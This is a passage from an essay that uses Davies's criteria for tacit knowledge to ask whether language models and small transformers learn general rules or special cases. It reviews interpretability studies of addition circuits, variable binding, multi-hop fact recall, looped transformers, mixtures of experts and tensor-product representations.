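Word forms may also follow clearer rules than facts do, because they are more predictable. Even a perfect mechanism for "plays the instrument" needs the model to have already learned each musician's instrument. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) applied the approach of Hernandez and colleagues to relations between word forms in GPT-J and Llama-7b. For these relations, the matrix W<sub>r</sub> alone worked nearly as well as the full formula, which includes the constant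 b<sub>r</sub>. The study did not test whether the models actually use such a map when they produce a word.

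## Do networks learn general rules or many special cases?

The answers to sums follow a rule, unlike facts about which instruments musicians play. Someone who can add can use a single method to work out any sum, including ones she has never seen. The clearest evidence that a trained network can have such a method comes from small transformers that only do addition.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, as the hours do on a clock. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs to add. The network trained on 30% of them and eventually got nearly all the others right, so it can't have relied on a list of the sums in its training data.

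Nanda and colleagues worked out its method from the weights. An ordinary clock, on which each hour takes up 30 degrees, shows the idea. Take 10 + 4, which makes 2 on a clock:

1. Replace each number with the cosine and sine of its angle. The number 10 is at 300 degrees, so it becomes (0.5, −0.87). The number 4 is at 120 degrees, so it becomes (−0.5, 0.87).
2. Use two identities from trigonometry to find the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

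   cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y ≈ 0.5

   sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y ≈ 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock.
3. Score every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1.

None of these steps is specific to 10 or 4. The sum 11 + 3 arrives at the same point as 10 + 4, and the scoring then treats the two sums alike.

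The right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong answer here, and with 113 numbers on the circle the closest wrong answer would score 0.998. The network widens the gap by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Suppose we add a second clock face on which each number is 150 degrees after the one before. For 10 + 4, the answers 1 and 3 score −0.87 on this face. When we add the scores from both faces, the right answer has a total of 2, its neighbours have 0, and no wrong answer has more than 1. The network of Nanda and colleagues used five circles.

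Removing any one of the five circles from the output made the loss much higher, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. The MLP layer's activations represent the sums along ten directions, two for each circle. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, above the roughly 4.7 that a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

Each of the five circles contributes to all 12,769 sums, so they are not separate mechanisms for different sums, in the way that List's entries cover different strings. The network should also pass Davies's test of revision. If we turned the points for the sum forward by one number on all five circles, every answer would change from a + b to a + b + 1, whereas a list would need 12,769 separate changes. The result for the network is a prediction from the method, since the experiments removed or replaced components but did not turn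 them.

### From memorising to a method

The network took time to learn this method. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on new sums for about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Then its accuracy on new sums climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*.

It looks like a sudden discovery, but Nanda and colleagues found that the method had been forming for thousands of epochs. At each stage they removed the five circles from the output and measured the loss on the training sums. If the network was relying on memorised answers, this should do little harm. They distinguished three phases:

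- *Memorisation* (up to epoch 1,400). The training loss fell even with the circles removed.
- *Circuit formation* (epochs 1,400 to 9,400). The network still got the training sums right, but removing the circles did more and more damage.
- *Cleanup* (epochs 9,400 to 14,000). The memorised solution faded, and the loss on new sums dropped suddenly.

In the middle phase, the network's behaviour barely changed, but the causes of that behaviour changed a great deal. Someone who saw only its answers would have missed this, as in the situation Quine imagined with his two grammars. In terms of the reading example, something like List was turning into something like Syst. The comparison is looser for the first phase, because the losses show only that the network wasn't using the circles, not that each sum had its own cause.

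Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a common training technique that keeps shrinking the weights. Memorising the training sums takes larger weights than using the circles, so weight decay favours the circles. Without it, or some similar pressure, their networks never learned to generalise on this task. With enough training sums, the delay disappeared. For thousands of epochs the network had both solutions at once. At epoch 5,000, for example, the circles were already helping to produce its answers, but so was whatever it had memorised, so there is no clear answer to whether it knew the rule at that point.

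### Different methods for the same sums

Another network can add equally well by a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many transformers on addition modulo 59. Some used the method above, called the Clock, and others used one called the Pizza.

The Pizza method also puts the numbers on a circle, but it then finds the midpoint between the two being added. On a clock, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 7 + 9 all make 4, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line is nearest the midpoint. This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 11 and 5, although the first sum makes 2 and the second makes 4.

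The difference shows up in the scores. If w is the angle between successive numbers, a single circle gives the answer c a score of

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of a circle. In a network whose attention layer always weighted the two numbers equally, the Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. This network was 32.8% accurate with one circle alone and 91.4% accurate with three. Using several circles made up for the weakness of each, because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be nearly opposite on another.

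Both methods give a network a common cause for all its sums, so both meet the causal constraint for the rule of addition. They differ in the finer rules that lead to the answer. With the Pizza, each circle's contribution also varies from sum to sum, so damage to one circle would disturb some sums far more than others. *Causal systematicity* doesn't require a cause to be equally strong every time. But if a circle contributes almost nothing to some sums, only the circles together are a cause of every sum.

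These methods belong to different networks, so this differs from the problem of several explanations fitting one network. Judging by its title, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that a more abstract description covers the different solutions. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) reports the trigonometric method in a recurrent network too, and supports this with interventions on the weights.

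Still, it is unclear whether most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained learned a general rule or many special cases. By their strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which the study left for later work. These networks may share some other mechanism, but perfect accuracy alone doesn't establish that.

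### Many rules of thumb

A language model learns addition alongside everything else in its training text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3) complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". They first used patching to find which parts of the models matter for the answer. A few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the middle and late MLP layers then raise the score of the right answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 units in each of those layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

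Many of these units follow simple rules of thumb. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important units to a pattern of this kind. Each unit raises the scores of some candidates without singling out the answer, and the right answer usually ends up with the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

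To test the idea, they switched off all the units that followed one rule of thumb. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts the rule applied to, and by less on other prompts. Most answers stayed correct because several other rules supported them. Switching off units from many of the rules that applied to a given prompt lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of units from rules that didn't apply to it.

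The rules of thumb also have gaps. A unit that normally responds to even first numbers may stay off for 226 − 68, for no apparent reason. The researchers found that prompts the model got wrong had more relevant units on average than prompts it got right, so a shortage of units doesn't explain the errors. On the prompts it got wrong, those units gave the right answer slightly less support in total.

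Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither memorise sums nor use a robust algorithm. By Davies's standard, though, a bag of heuristics is closer to Syst than to List. Each unit helps with many cases, and each case needs several units, as with Syst's letter-sound rules. Such a model could tacitly know that certain subtractions have answers between 150 and 180, provided that the unit for that range reliably responds to all of them. It would lack a single cause for subtraction as such, much as Syst lacks one for the rule that consonant letters have consonant sounds.

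They also looked for an earlier method that the rules of thumb might have replaced in Pythia-6.9B, but found none. The rules built up gradually, and switching off the relevant ones ruined the model's answers at every stage they checked. But the first of those stages was after 23,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the model was already fairly good at arithmetic, so it may have begun by memorising.

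### A helix of numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a conclusion that sounds quite different. They tested three models on the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

All three models represent a number by its place on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a generalised helix. When the models add 36 and 59, 36 is 0.6 of the way round the circle of 10 and 59 is 0.9. Together they make 1.5 turns, which ends at 0.5, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle of 100 they make 0.36 + 0.59 = 0.95 of a turn, which gives 95. A noisy reading of the circle of 100 might give 94 or 96, but the circle of 10 would correct the last digit.

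To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with a different first number, then replaced that number's vector with the one the helix predicts for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the original answer's score 86% as much as restoring the model's own vector for the original number did. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect, which is good evidence that the result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility. On three other tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the vectors, so the models may use additional structure for those tasks.

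They also traced the steps of the addition in GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers use it to produce the answer. They could not isolate the calculation that combines the helices. They suspect that it uses trigonometric identities, as the Clock does, but say this may be only one of several methods working in parallel. The sum's helix also had less effect on the answer in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

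### Two pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for its MLP layers, made up of 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the original units. They then traced which features affect which others on a given prompt. Because the substitute is imperfect, they tested their findings by intervening on the original model.

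Researchers found that a language model computes 36 + 59 through two parallel pathways. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses only the last digits. It has a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, in either order, and this leads to features for answers ending in 5. Together the pathways give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the 1, as children learn at school. Such reports can be wrong, as Chomsky said of speakers' reports about their grammar.

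The feature for 6 and 9 is a kind of entry in a memorised addition table. If the order of the digits doesn't matter, such a table needs 55 entries, and the entry for 6 and 9 covers 200 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature active outside explicit sums too, where the model predicts the end time of an astronomical measurement or the year of a journal article from its volume number. For example, volume 36 of a journal that started in 1960 is from 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

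Here the feature passes Davies's test of revision. Across very different texts, it seems to be a common cause of the network's following the rule that a 6 and a 9 make a number ending in 5. But these examples were selected because the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they don't report how often the feature fails to respond when it should.

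### Do the accounts of addition conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so a difference in models can't explain the conflict between their findings. Much of the conflict disappears once we consider what a single unit does. A unit that takes its input from the circle of 10 at a certain angle is most active for sums with a certain last digit. One that takes its input from the line or the circle of 100 is most active for sums in a certain range. A list of what such units respond to therefore looks like a bag of heuristics, even though their inputs come from a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the total input to each of the important units in GPT-J largely fits a formula made up of these lines and circles.

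The pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku also fit this picture. The rough pathway gives the sort of information that the line and the circle of 100 carry, and the precise pathway gives the sort that the circle of 10 carries.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two positions on the circle of 10, and how the model performs it remains in dispute. The model could use a single calculation for every pair of last digits, or it could look up each pair separately, as the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggest. Both methods would produce the same helix for the sum, so finding the helix doesn't tell us which one the model uses. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued, about an earlier study of circular number codes, that such codes are only part of the mechanism, and the later results don't rule this out.

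All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may add differently. Models that read numbers one digit at a time would need extra steps to combine the digits before adding.

### Following a chain of variables

Many rules apply to whatever items fill certain places. In a computer program, for example, the rule for finding a variable's value is the same whatever the variable's name or value. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights on programs of 17 lines. Given a program containing the lines "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", the network should output 2 as the value of w. These chains of assignments were up to four steps long and surrounded by irrelevant lines.

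The network first guessed among the digits and was right about 12% of the time. It then reached 56% by favouring the number on the first or second line, which often worked because of how the researchers had generated the programs. Later in training its accuracy rose to over 99.9% on programs it hadn't seen.

Interventions showed that the network follows a chain by moving information about the value from line to line through particular attention heads, one of which serves both the second and third steps. The researchers also found separate subspaces for numbers and variable names. Swapping the contents of these subspaces between two programs produced the predicted answer in 92.17% of cases for numbers and 87.08% for names. The remaining failures may mean that the subspaces are incomplete or that other parts of the network contribute, but the success rates alone don't show which.

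The network never lost its shortcut for the first line. When the answer is on that line, an early layer still copies it straight to the end of the program, and changing the copied value there changed the answer more than 80% of the time throughout training. The general mechanism takes over when the shortcut would be wrong. So the network conforms almost perfectly to one rule, even though its answers for some programs come largely from the shortcut.

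Davies's patterns are semantic. The semantic rule here is that a variable has the value at the end of its chain, and relative to that rule the network's causes overlap only in part. We could say that the general mechanism is a common cause relative to a narrower rule, which covers only programs whose answer is not on the first line. But that restriction is not semantic, because the line on which a number appears makes no difference to what the program means.

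### Patterns without shared words

The programs at least reuse the same 26 letters and ten digits, but an abstract pattern can apply to items that have nothing in common. Suppose a prompt contains "dog sun dog", then "pen hat pen", then "cup sky". The next word should be "cup", because the third item always repeats the first. These cases share only a relation between positions. The embeddings of "dog", "pen" and "cup" need not be close together, so the similarity that Budding relies on at the embedding layer can't bring these cases under one rule.

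Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism behind this ability in Llama3-70B. They describe three kinds of attention heads:

- *Symbol abstraction heads*, in the early layers, turn each item into an abstract variable based on its relations to the others. In the example, they would mark "cup" as the first item of its group.
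- *Symbolic induction heads*, in the middle layers, continue the pattern of variables. They would predict that the first item comes next.
- *Retrieval heads*, in the later layers, find the word that belongs to the predicted variable, here "cup".

If this is right, it is close to what Davies asked for. After the first stage, "dog", "pen" and "cup" would share a property that marks their role in the pattern, and the second-stage heads would respond to that property whatever the words were. How strict the common cause is depends on whether the heads do this for every kind of word or only for most.

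*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a similar task. Networks that saw few words and few rules first solved it with simple statistics and developed the symbolic mechanisms only after further training, which the paper compares to grokking. A network could therefore do well on tests that cover a narrow range of examples before it has the general mechanism.

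### The same meaning in three languages

Translations of a sentence can also have no words in common. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku prompts in English, French and Chinese that ask for the opposite of "small". They found three groups of features, which represent the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to, and the language of the answer.

They could change each of these separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. Features for "hot" from an English prompt likewise made the model give the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. This is much like copying a first letter in the Syst-like network.

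However, the synonym features had to be about four times their normal strength before the answer changed. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, an effect that appears only at unnatural strength is weaker evidence about ordinary processing. The overlap between the languages is also incomplete. Of 27 features in the groups that seemed to be multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only ten were important enough to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three. The first and last layers depend heavily on the language, and the shared features have stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones.

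Sharing across languages seems to grow as models improve. Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active for whole paragraphs and their translations, and found more overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the share of units common to several languages has risen with successive generations of models, and switching those units off does disproportionate harm.

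### Sorting the cases

Partial overlap falls between a strict common cause and separate causes. Either each cause helps produce many of the transitions but none helps produce all of them, or a second route produces some of the transitions.

| Network | Rule | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer of Nanda and colleagues, early in training | Addition modulo 113 | Probably separate |
| The same network, fully trained | Addition modulo 113 | Strict common cause |
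| Pizza networks of Zhong and colleagues | Addition modulo 59 | Strict common cause, if we count all the circles together |
| Llama3-70B | Abstract patterns | Strict common cause, if Yang and colleagues are right |
| Transformer of Wu and colleagues | Value at the end of a chain | Partial overlap |
| GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the Llama models | Ordinary addition | Partial overlap, unless one calculation combines the helices |
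| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ordinary addition | Partial overlap |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Opposites in three languages | Partial overlap, with most sharing in the middle layers |

BERT's directions for grammatical number would also belong with the partial overlaps for now, since other cues may affect the verb too.

The clearest common cause is in a network trained on a single task for thousands of epochs. The language models had to learn many tasks at once, and the case for a common cause in them is often stronger for a narrower rule. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, may have a strict common cause for all sums in which last digits of 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5, but 55 separate causes for adding last digits in general, one for each pair of digits. That would not by itself make it a poor adder. Many people have memorised the same table, and we still say they know how to add because they apply one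 procedure to every column of digits. The corresponding question for the model is whether one mechanism combines the rough sum with the last digit in every case, or whether that step is another table.

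## Which features of the architecture matter?

Training sets a network's weights, but the architecture determines where the network uses each of them. If the network uses the same weights in two places, one mechanism serves both. With separate weights, training has to produce the mechanism twice, or one place will lack it.

### One set of weights for every position

The small reading network with 15 connections has one input unit for the "d" in "den" and another for the "d" in "bad". Each has its own connection to a sound, so if "d" changed its sound everywhere, we would have to change two connections. A transformer avoids this duplication because each layer applies the same weights at every position. A recurrent network also avoids it. It reads its input one item at a time, applies the same weights at each step, and carries a state forward to the next.

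Sharing weights across positions does not guarantee the same result for a word in every context, because attention changes the word's vector depending on the context. It also does not guarantee that the weights contain a rule rather than a list. If we ran the list-like reading network, with its 125 middle units, at every position in a line of text, it would read "bat" through the same unit wherever the word occurred, but it would still have no rule for "b".

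In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea (2023) makes a similar point about convolutional networks, which apply one set of weights to every region of an image. Such a network may process two patterns of edges quite differently, even though it processes each pattern the same way wherever it appears.

### Rules about particular things and rules about anything

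Shea uses the point to illustrate a broader distinction. A computational step is *content-specific* if it tends to lead from truths to truths only because of what its particular inputs and outputs represent. For example, the step from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" works because dogs bark, and we can't use it to draw conclusions about parrots. The inference from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is *non-content-specific*, because the same step works for meerkats or anything else.

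Davies's distinction differs from Shea's. Syst's 15 rules are all content-specific, since the sound of "d" can't be inferred from the sound of "b", and so are List's 125 entries. A network that performs only content-specific steps can therefore still have tacit knowledge of many rules. Shea's distinction matters for rules that cover an open range of items, such as "the third item repeats the first". A network could conform to this rule through a separate cause for each word, but a single cause for all the words would have to work the same way whichever word it was given.

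Every network multiplies activations by weights and adds up the products, whatever the input. Shea does not count this as non-content-specific computation, because his distinction applies to the patterns of activation that represent content, not to the arithmetic that produces them.

Shea expects most steps between the layers of a basic network to be content-specific, because training rewards many particular responses. You can't infer which pictures should be labelled "cherry" from which should be labelled "train". His clearest exceptions are networks with a separate memory store, which use the same calculation to compare the current situation with each stored one, whatever the two contain. He also mentions evidence that some parts of transformers perform relatively non-content-specific operations, such as attending to whichever word is the object of a sentence.

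### Attention as routing

Attention makes such operations easier to learn. Once a head's shares are fixed, it applies the same operation to every word, so it doesn't need a separate entry for each one. For example, if it gives a share of 0.9 to the first item in a group, it delivers nine-tenths of that item's value vector, whether the item is "cup" or "pen".

An older feedforward network, in which activity passes from layer to layer through fixed connections, can also copy an item from a fixed place. But if the item is sometimes the third word and sometimes the fifth, the network needs connections from both places and extra units to suppress the irrelevant one. An attention head can copy either word by changing the share of attention it gives to each.

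The design does not guarantee that the shares depend only on an item's role. A head calculates them from the same vectors that contain the content, so it might find the subject of a sentence when the subject is a common name and miss it when the name is rare. Training has to produce queries and keys that depend only on the role. The heads that follow chains of variables in computer programs suggest that training can come close to this. The matrix that produces the value vectors can also lose information, for example by passing on a person's nationality but not her profession.

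### Facts stored twice

A transformer shares weights across positions but not across layers, so a fact that is only in the weights of layer 10 can't be looked up at layer 20. This matters for questions that chain two facts. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied how six Llama and Pythia models handle such questions in *Hopping Too Late*.

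They copied vectors into another prompt that makes the model describe what a vector represents. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the connecting entity (here Lennon) first appeared at around layer 8 on average, at the word "Imagine". The final answer first appeared at around layer 17, at the end of the prompt. These averages include only the correctly answered questions where the method could read the entity, which was 49% of them for the connecting entity and 71% for the answer.

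Models often fail on chained questions even when they know both facts. Biran and colleagues suspected that by the time a model has identified Lennon, the remaining layers may not contain the fact about his spouse. To test this, they recorded a vector at a later layer, reran the prompt, and inserted the vector at an earlier layer. This *back-patching* produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position. However, they counted a question as solved if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 40 layers has hundreds of pairs, so some of these successes may be luck.

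If their explanation is right, a model that answers both "The spouse of John Lennon is" and the question about "Imagine" may be using two copies of one fact. The two answers would then have no common cause for the step from Lennon to Ono, and changing one copy would not change the other. This might be one reason facts edited with ROME combine poorly with other facts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, reproduced the failure in an eight-layer transformer. They trained it on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities, together with 273,600 chained questions, but kept 5% of the facts out of the chained training questions. The network eventually answered new questions perfectly when both facts came from the other 95%, and it also improved when only the earlier fact in the chain came from the 5%. When the later fact came from the 5%, accuracy stayed near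 chance however long they trained the network.

An interchange intervention helps to locate the problem. Several facts can lead to the same connecting entity, so Zhang and colleagues took the entity's vector from one fact and inserted it into a chained question that reached the entity through another. This usually prevented the right answer early in training but usually didn't later, and the change coincided with the improvement on new questions. The network had apparently come to represent the entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it, which is what Davies's syntactic constraint requires.

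The upper layers lacked a mechanism for using this representation. When the network answers a direct question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into an output. Training on direct questions therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to look up the fact. In support of this, Zhang and colleagues found that a single matrix could map the layer 5 vector almost exactly to the final vector for direct questions, but not for chained ones.

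### Using the same layers again

A *looped transformer* passes its vectors through a block of layers and then feeds the results back into the same block. If f is the block and h⁽⁰⁾ the input vectors, then

h⁽¹⁾ = f(h⁽⁰⁾), h⁽²⁾ = f(h⁽¹⁾), and so on.

A fact in the block's weights is then available each time the block is used. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 40,000 invented facts and the same division between 95% and 5%. A network that used a block of four layers only once, as in an ordinary transformer, never learned to combine two facts from the 5%. A network that used the block twice learned to after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and one that used it four times needed only about 2,000. An ordinary transformer with eight separate layers does as much computation as the block used twice but never succeeded, so the improvement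 came from reusing the weights rather than from the extra computation.

Zhang and colleagues got a similar improvement by making the upper four layers of their network share weights with the lower four. Accuracy rose to 97% when only the later fact came from the 5%, and to 84% when both facts did. The benefit was smaller for a Llama-style network trained on real facts in ordinary English, which reached 74% and 62%.

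A loop lets a network use one mechanism for both steps, but doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a looped transformer on two sets of 5,000 facts about different entities, with chained questions from only one set. Early in training, the network answered those questions by the end of the first pass, so it had memorised the answers. Later it mostly needed the second pass, which suggests that it had begun to combine facts. It then correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the set used in the chained training questions, but only 8.3% about the other set.

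After the first pass, the network's vector already gave the right connecting entity a probability of almost 1 in both sets. But the vector pointed in a different direction from that entity's embedding. The cosine of the angle between them was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Fu and colleagues therefore found the most probable token at that point and mixed its embedding with the vector in roughly equal parts. This raised accuracy on both sets to nearly 100% without further training.

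This result separates two of Davies's constraints. The block had a mechanism for getting from the connecting entity to the answer, because it answered direct questions perfectly. But on the second pass, the entity often arrived in a form that didn't activate the mechanism, although a probe-like test could identify it. The design supplied one mechanism, but training didn't give all its inputs a shared property. Fu and colleagues then built a network that adds the embedding automatically between passes, and it reached nearly perfect accuracy on both sets. In language models with 440 million weights, the same change raised the average score on seven standard tests only from 49.3 to 50.5.

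Looping also has the drawback of leaving a model with fewer distinct weights for storing knowledge than an ordinary model of the same depth, according to *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026). The study found that looping mainly improved mathematical reasoning, while adding separate memory banks helped restore performance on common-sense questions. A design that lets a model use one stored fact for many purposes may therefore hold fewer facts.

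### Splitting a layer into experts

Many recent language models are *mixtures of experts*, which replace an MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and use a router to select a few of them for each token. This could split a mechanism. Suppose Syst had one set of 15 rules for print and another for handwriting. She would have two causes for each letter-sound pattern and could lose one while keeping the other. A router would have the same effect if it sent different wordings of a question to different experts with separate copies of the fact. Because each expert is either selected or not, the router might even send two vectors that are close together to different experts. Budding's assumption that closeness ensures similar processing would then fail.

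Routing could also keep related cases together. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) shows how such a model can store facts in circuits that each serve one kind of task, and cites evidence that some experts specialise in relations such as a country's capital. The results in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) suggest that models differ in this. Removing the ten experts that a model used most for capitals lowered its score from 0.71 to 0.40 in Qwen 1.5-MoE, but only from 1.0 to 0.93 in Mixtral. (A score of 1 means that the model always ranked the right answer first.)

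In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) used a form of causal tracing on two models. They restored either a whole layer's contribution at the end of the prompt or one expert's contribution. In a Qwen3 model that uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, one expert accounted for about half of the chosen layer's effect. Restoring its contribution helped only if that contribution came from a run on the same fact. But they had chosen this expert partly because the router selected it for at least half of the facts in an initial sample, so it can't be a cause specific to one fact.

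In Mixtral, which uses two of eight experts at a time, the expert that Lu and colleagues chose helped less than the other active one. But the pair that the router selected did better, on average, than other pairs, so the best candidate for a common cause in Mixtral is the pair. Lu and colleagues caution that their method doesn't show where the models store facts, and that the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast to the number of experts.

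Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, asked two models the same factual questions in many languages. For each question, they looked for experts that were more active in the languages where the model answered correctly than in those where it failed. Switching off about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts made the model fail in over 40% of cases. They take the remaining successes as a sign that the models store knowledge redundantly and in many places. Such redundancy would count against a single common cause, but the method may instead have missed some important experts. The results cover only facts that the models knew unreliably, because the method needs both successes and failures.

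### Tensor products

Adding up vectors for John, loving and Mary doesn't record who loves whom. Smolensky proposed a solution in 1990. Each sentence has *roles*, such as lover and beloved, and *fillers*, such as John and Mary, each with its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, which gives their tensor product. We then represent the sentence by adding up the tensor products for all its roles.

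For example, take these invented vectors:

John = (5, 5), Mary = (5, −5)

lover = (0.6, 0.8), beloved = (0.8, −0.6)

Binding John to the role of lover gives (3, 4, 3, 4), and binding Mary to the role of beloved gives (4, −3, −4, 3). Their sum, (7, 1, −1, 7), represents "John loves Mary". The same steps give (7, 1, 1, −7) for "Mary loves John".

To find out who the lover is, we split the four numbers into two pairs and multiply each pair by the vector for the lover role. For "John loves Mary", this gives

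7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5

−1 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.8 = 5

The result is (5, 5), which is John. For "Mary loves John", the same calculation gives (5, −5), which is Mary. The beloved has no effect on the result because the two role vectors are at right angles. The method also works with other role vectors, as long as none is a combination of the others, but the calculation then needs different weights.

The representation is distributed, since each of the four numbers depends on both names. Yet this calculation gives (5, 5) for all sentences with John as the lover, an exact shared property that a later layer can respond to. The calculation is also non-content-specific in Shea's sense, because it recovers any filler in the same way.

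Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product are not present in the vector the way "John" is present in a written sentence, and so cannot have effects of their own. This is a serious objection to Smolensky's claim to have explained why the ability to think "John loves Mary" comes with the ability to think "Mary loves John". It matters less for Davies's syntactic constraint, which doesn't require symbols as parts. The practical drawback of tensor products is their size. With 1,000 numbers for each filler and 20 for each role, a sentence needs 20,000 numbers, and sentences within sentences need more.

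Ordinary networks may learn something similar without anyone building it in. In *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2019), McCoy, Linzen, Dunbar and Smolensky studied recurrent networks that compress a sequence of digits into one vector and then reproduce the sequence from it. They fitted tensor products to the vectors and passed these approximations to the part of the network that writes out the digits. That part could still reproduce the sequences, so the tensor products captured what it needed. But for four models trained on natural sentences, adding up word vectors without any roles accounted for most of the representations, and including roles improved the fit only slightly.

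In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy, Linzen and Smolensky (2020) applied a program that learns the roles to a recurrent network that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. When they replaced one bound word in a vector with another in the same role, the output changed as their analysis predicted. This is a test by revision, so it gives better evidence of common causes than a good fit does. It does not show that a large language model trained on ordinary text represents sentences in this way.

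### What each design guarantees

The table compares the designs in their basic forms. A designer can combine them, for example by adding experts to a looped transformer.

| Network | Guaranteed shared property in the inputs | Guaranteed sharing of mechanisms | What training has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Only what the designer's input code provides | None between positions or layers | Any mechanism that serves several cases |
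| Recurrent | The same input vector for a word at every step | The same weights at every step | A state that preserves earlier items in a usable form |
| Transformer | The same embedding for a token in every prompt | The same weights at every position in a layer, but not in different layers | Attention that follows roles, and copies of a fact in every layer that needs it |
| Looped transformer | The same as for a transformer | The same weights at every position and on every pass | Vectors that the block can use again on its next pass |
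| Tensor-product | The same recoverable component whenever a filler has the same role | None, although one read-out can serve every filler | A mechanism that uses the recovered fillers, unless the designer builds one |

None of these designs guarantees that the cases covered by a rule about meaning have a common cause. Each can instead contain a list that treats the cases separately. Even a tensor-product network could pass its well-organised vectors to a later layer that has a separate unit for every sentence.

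### Training for new combinations

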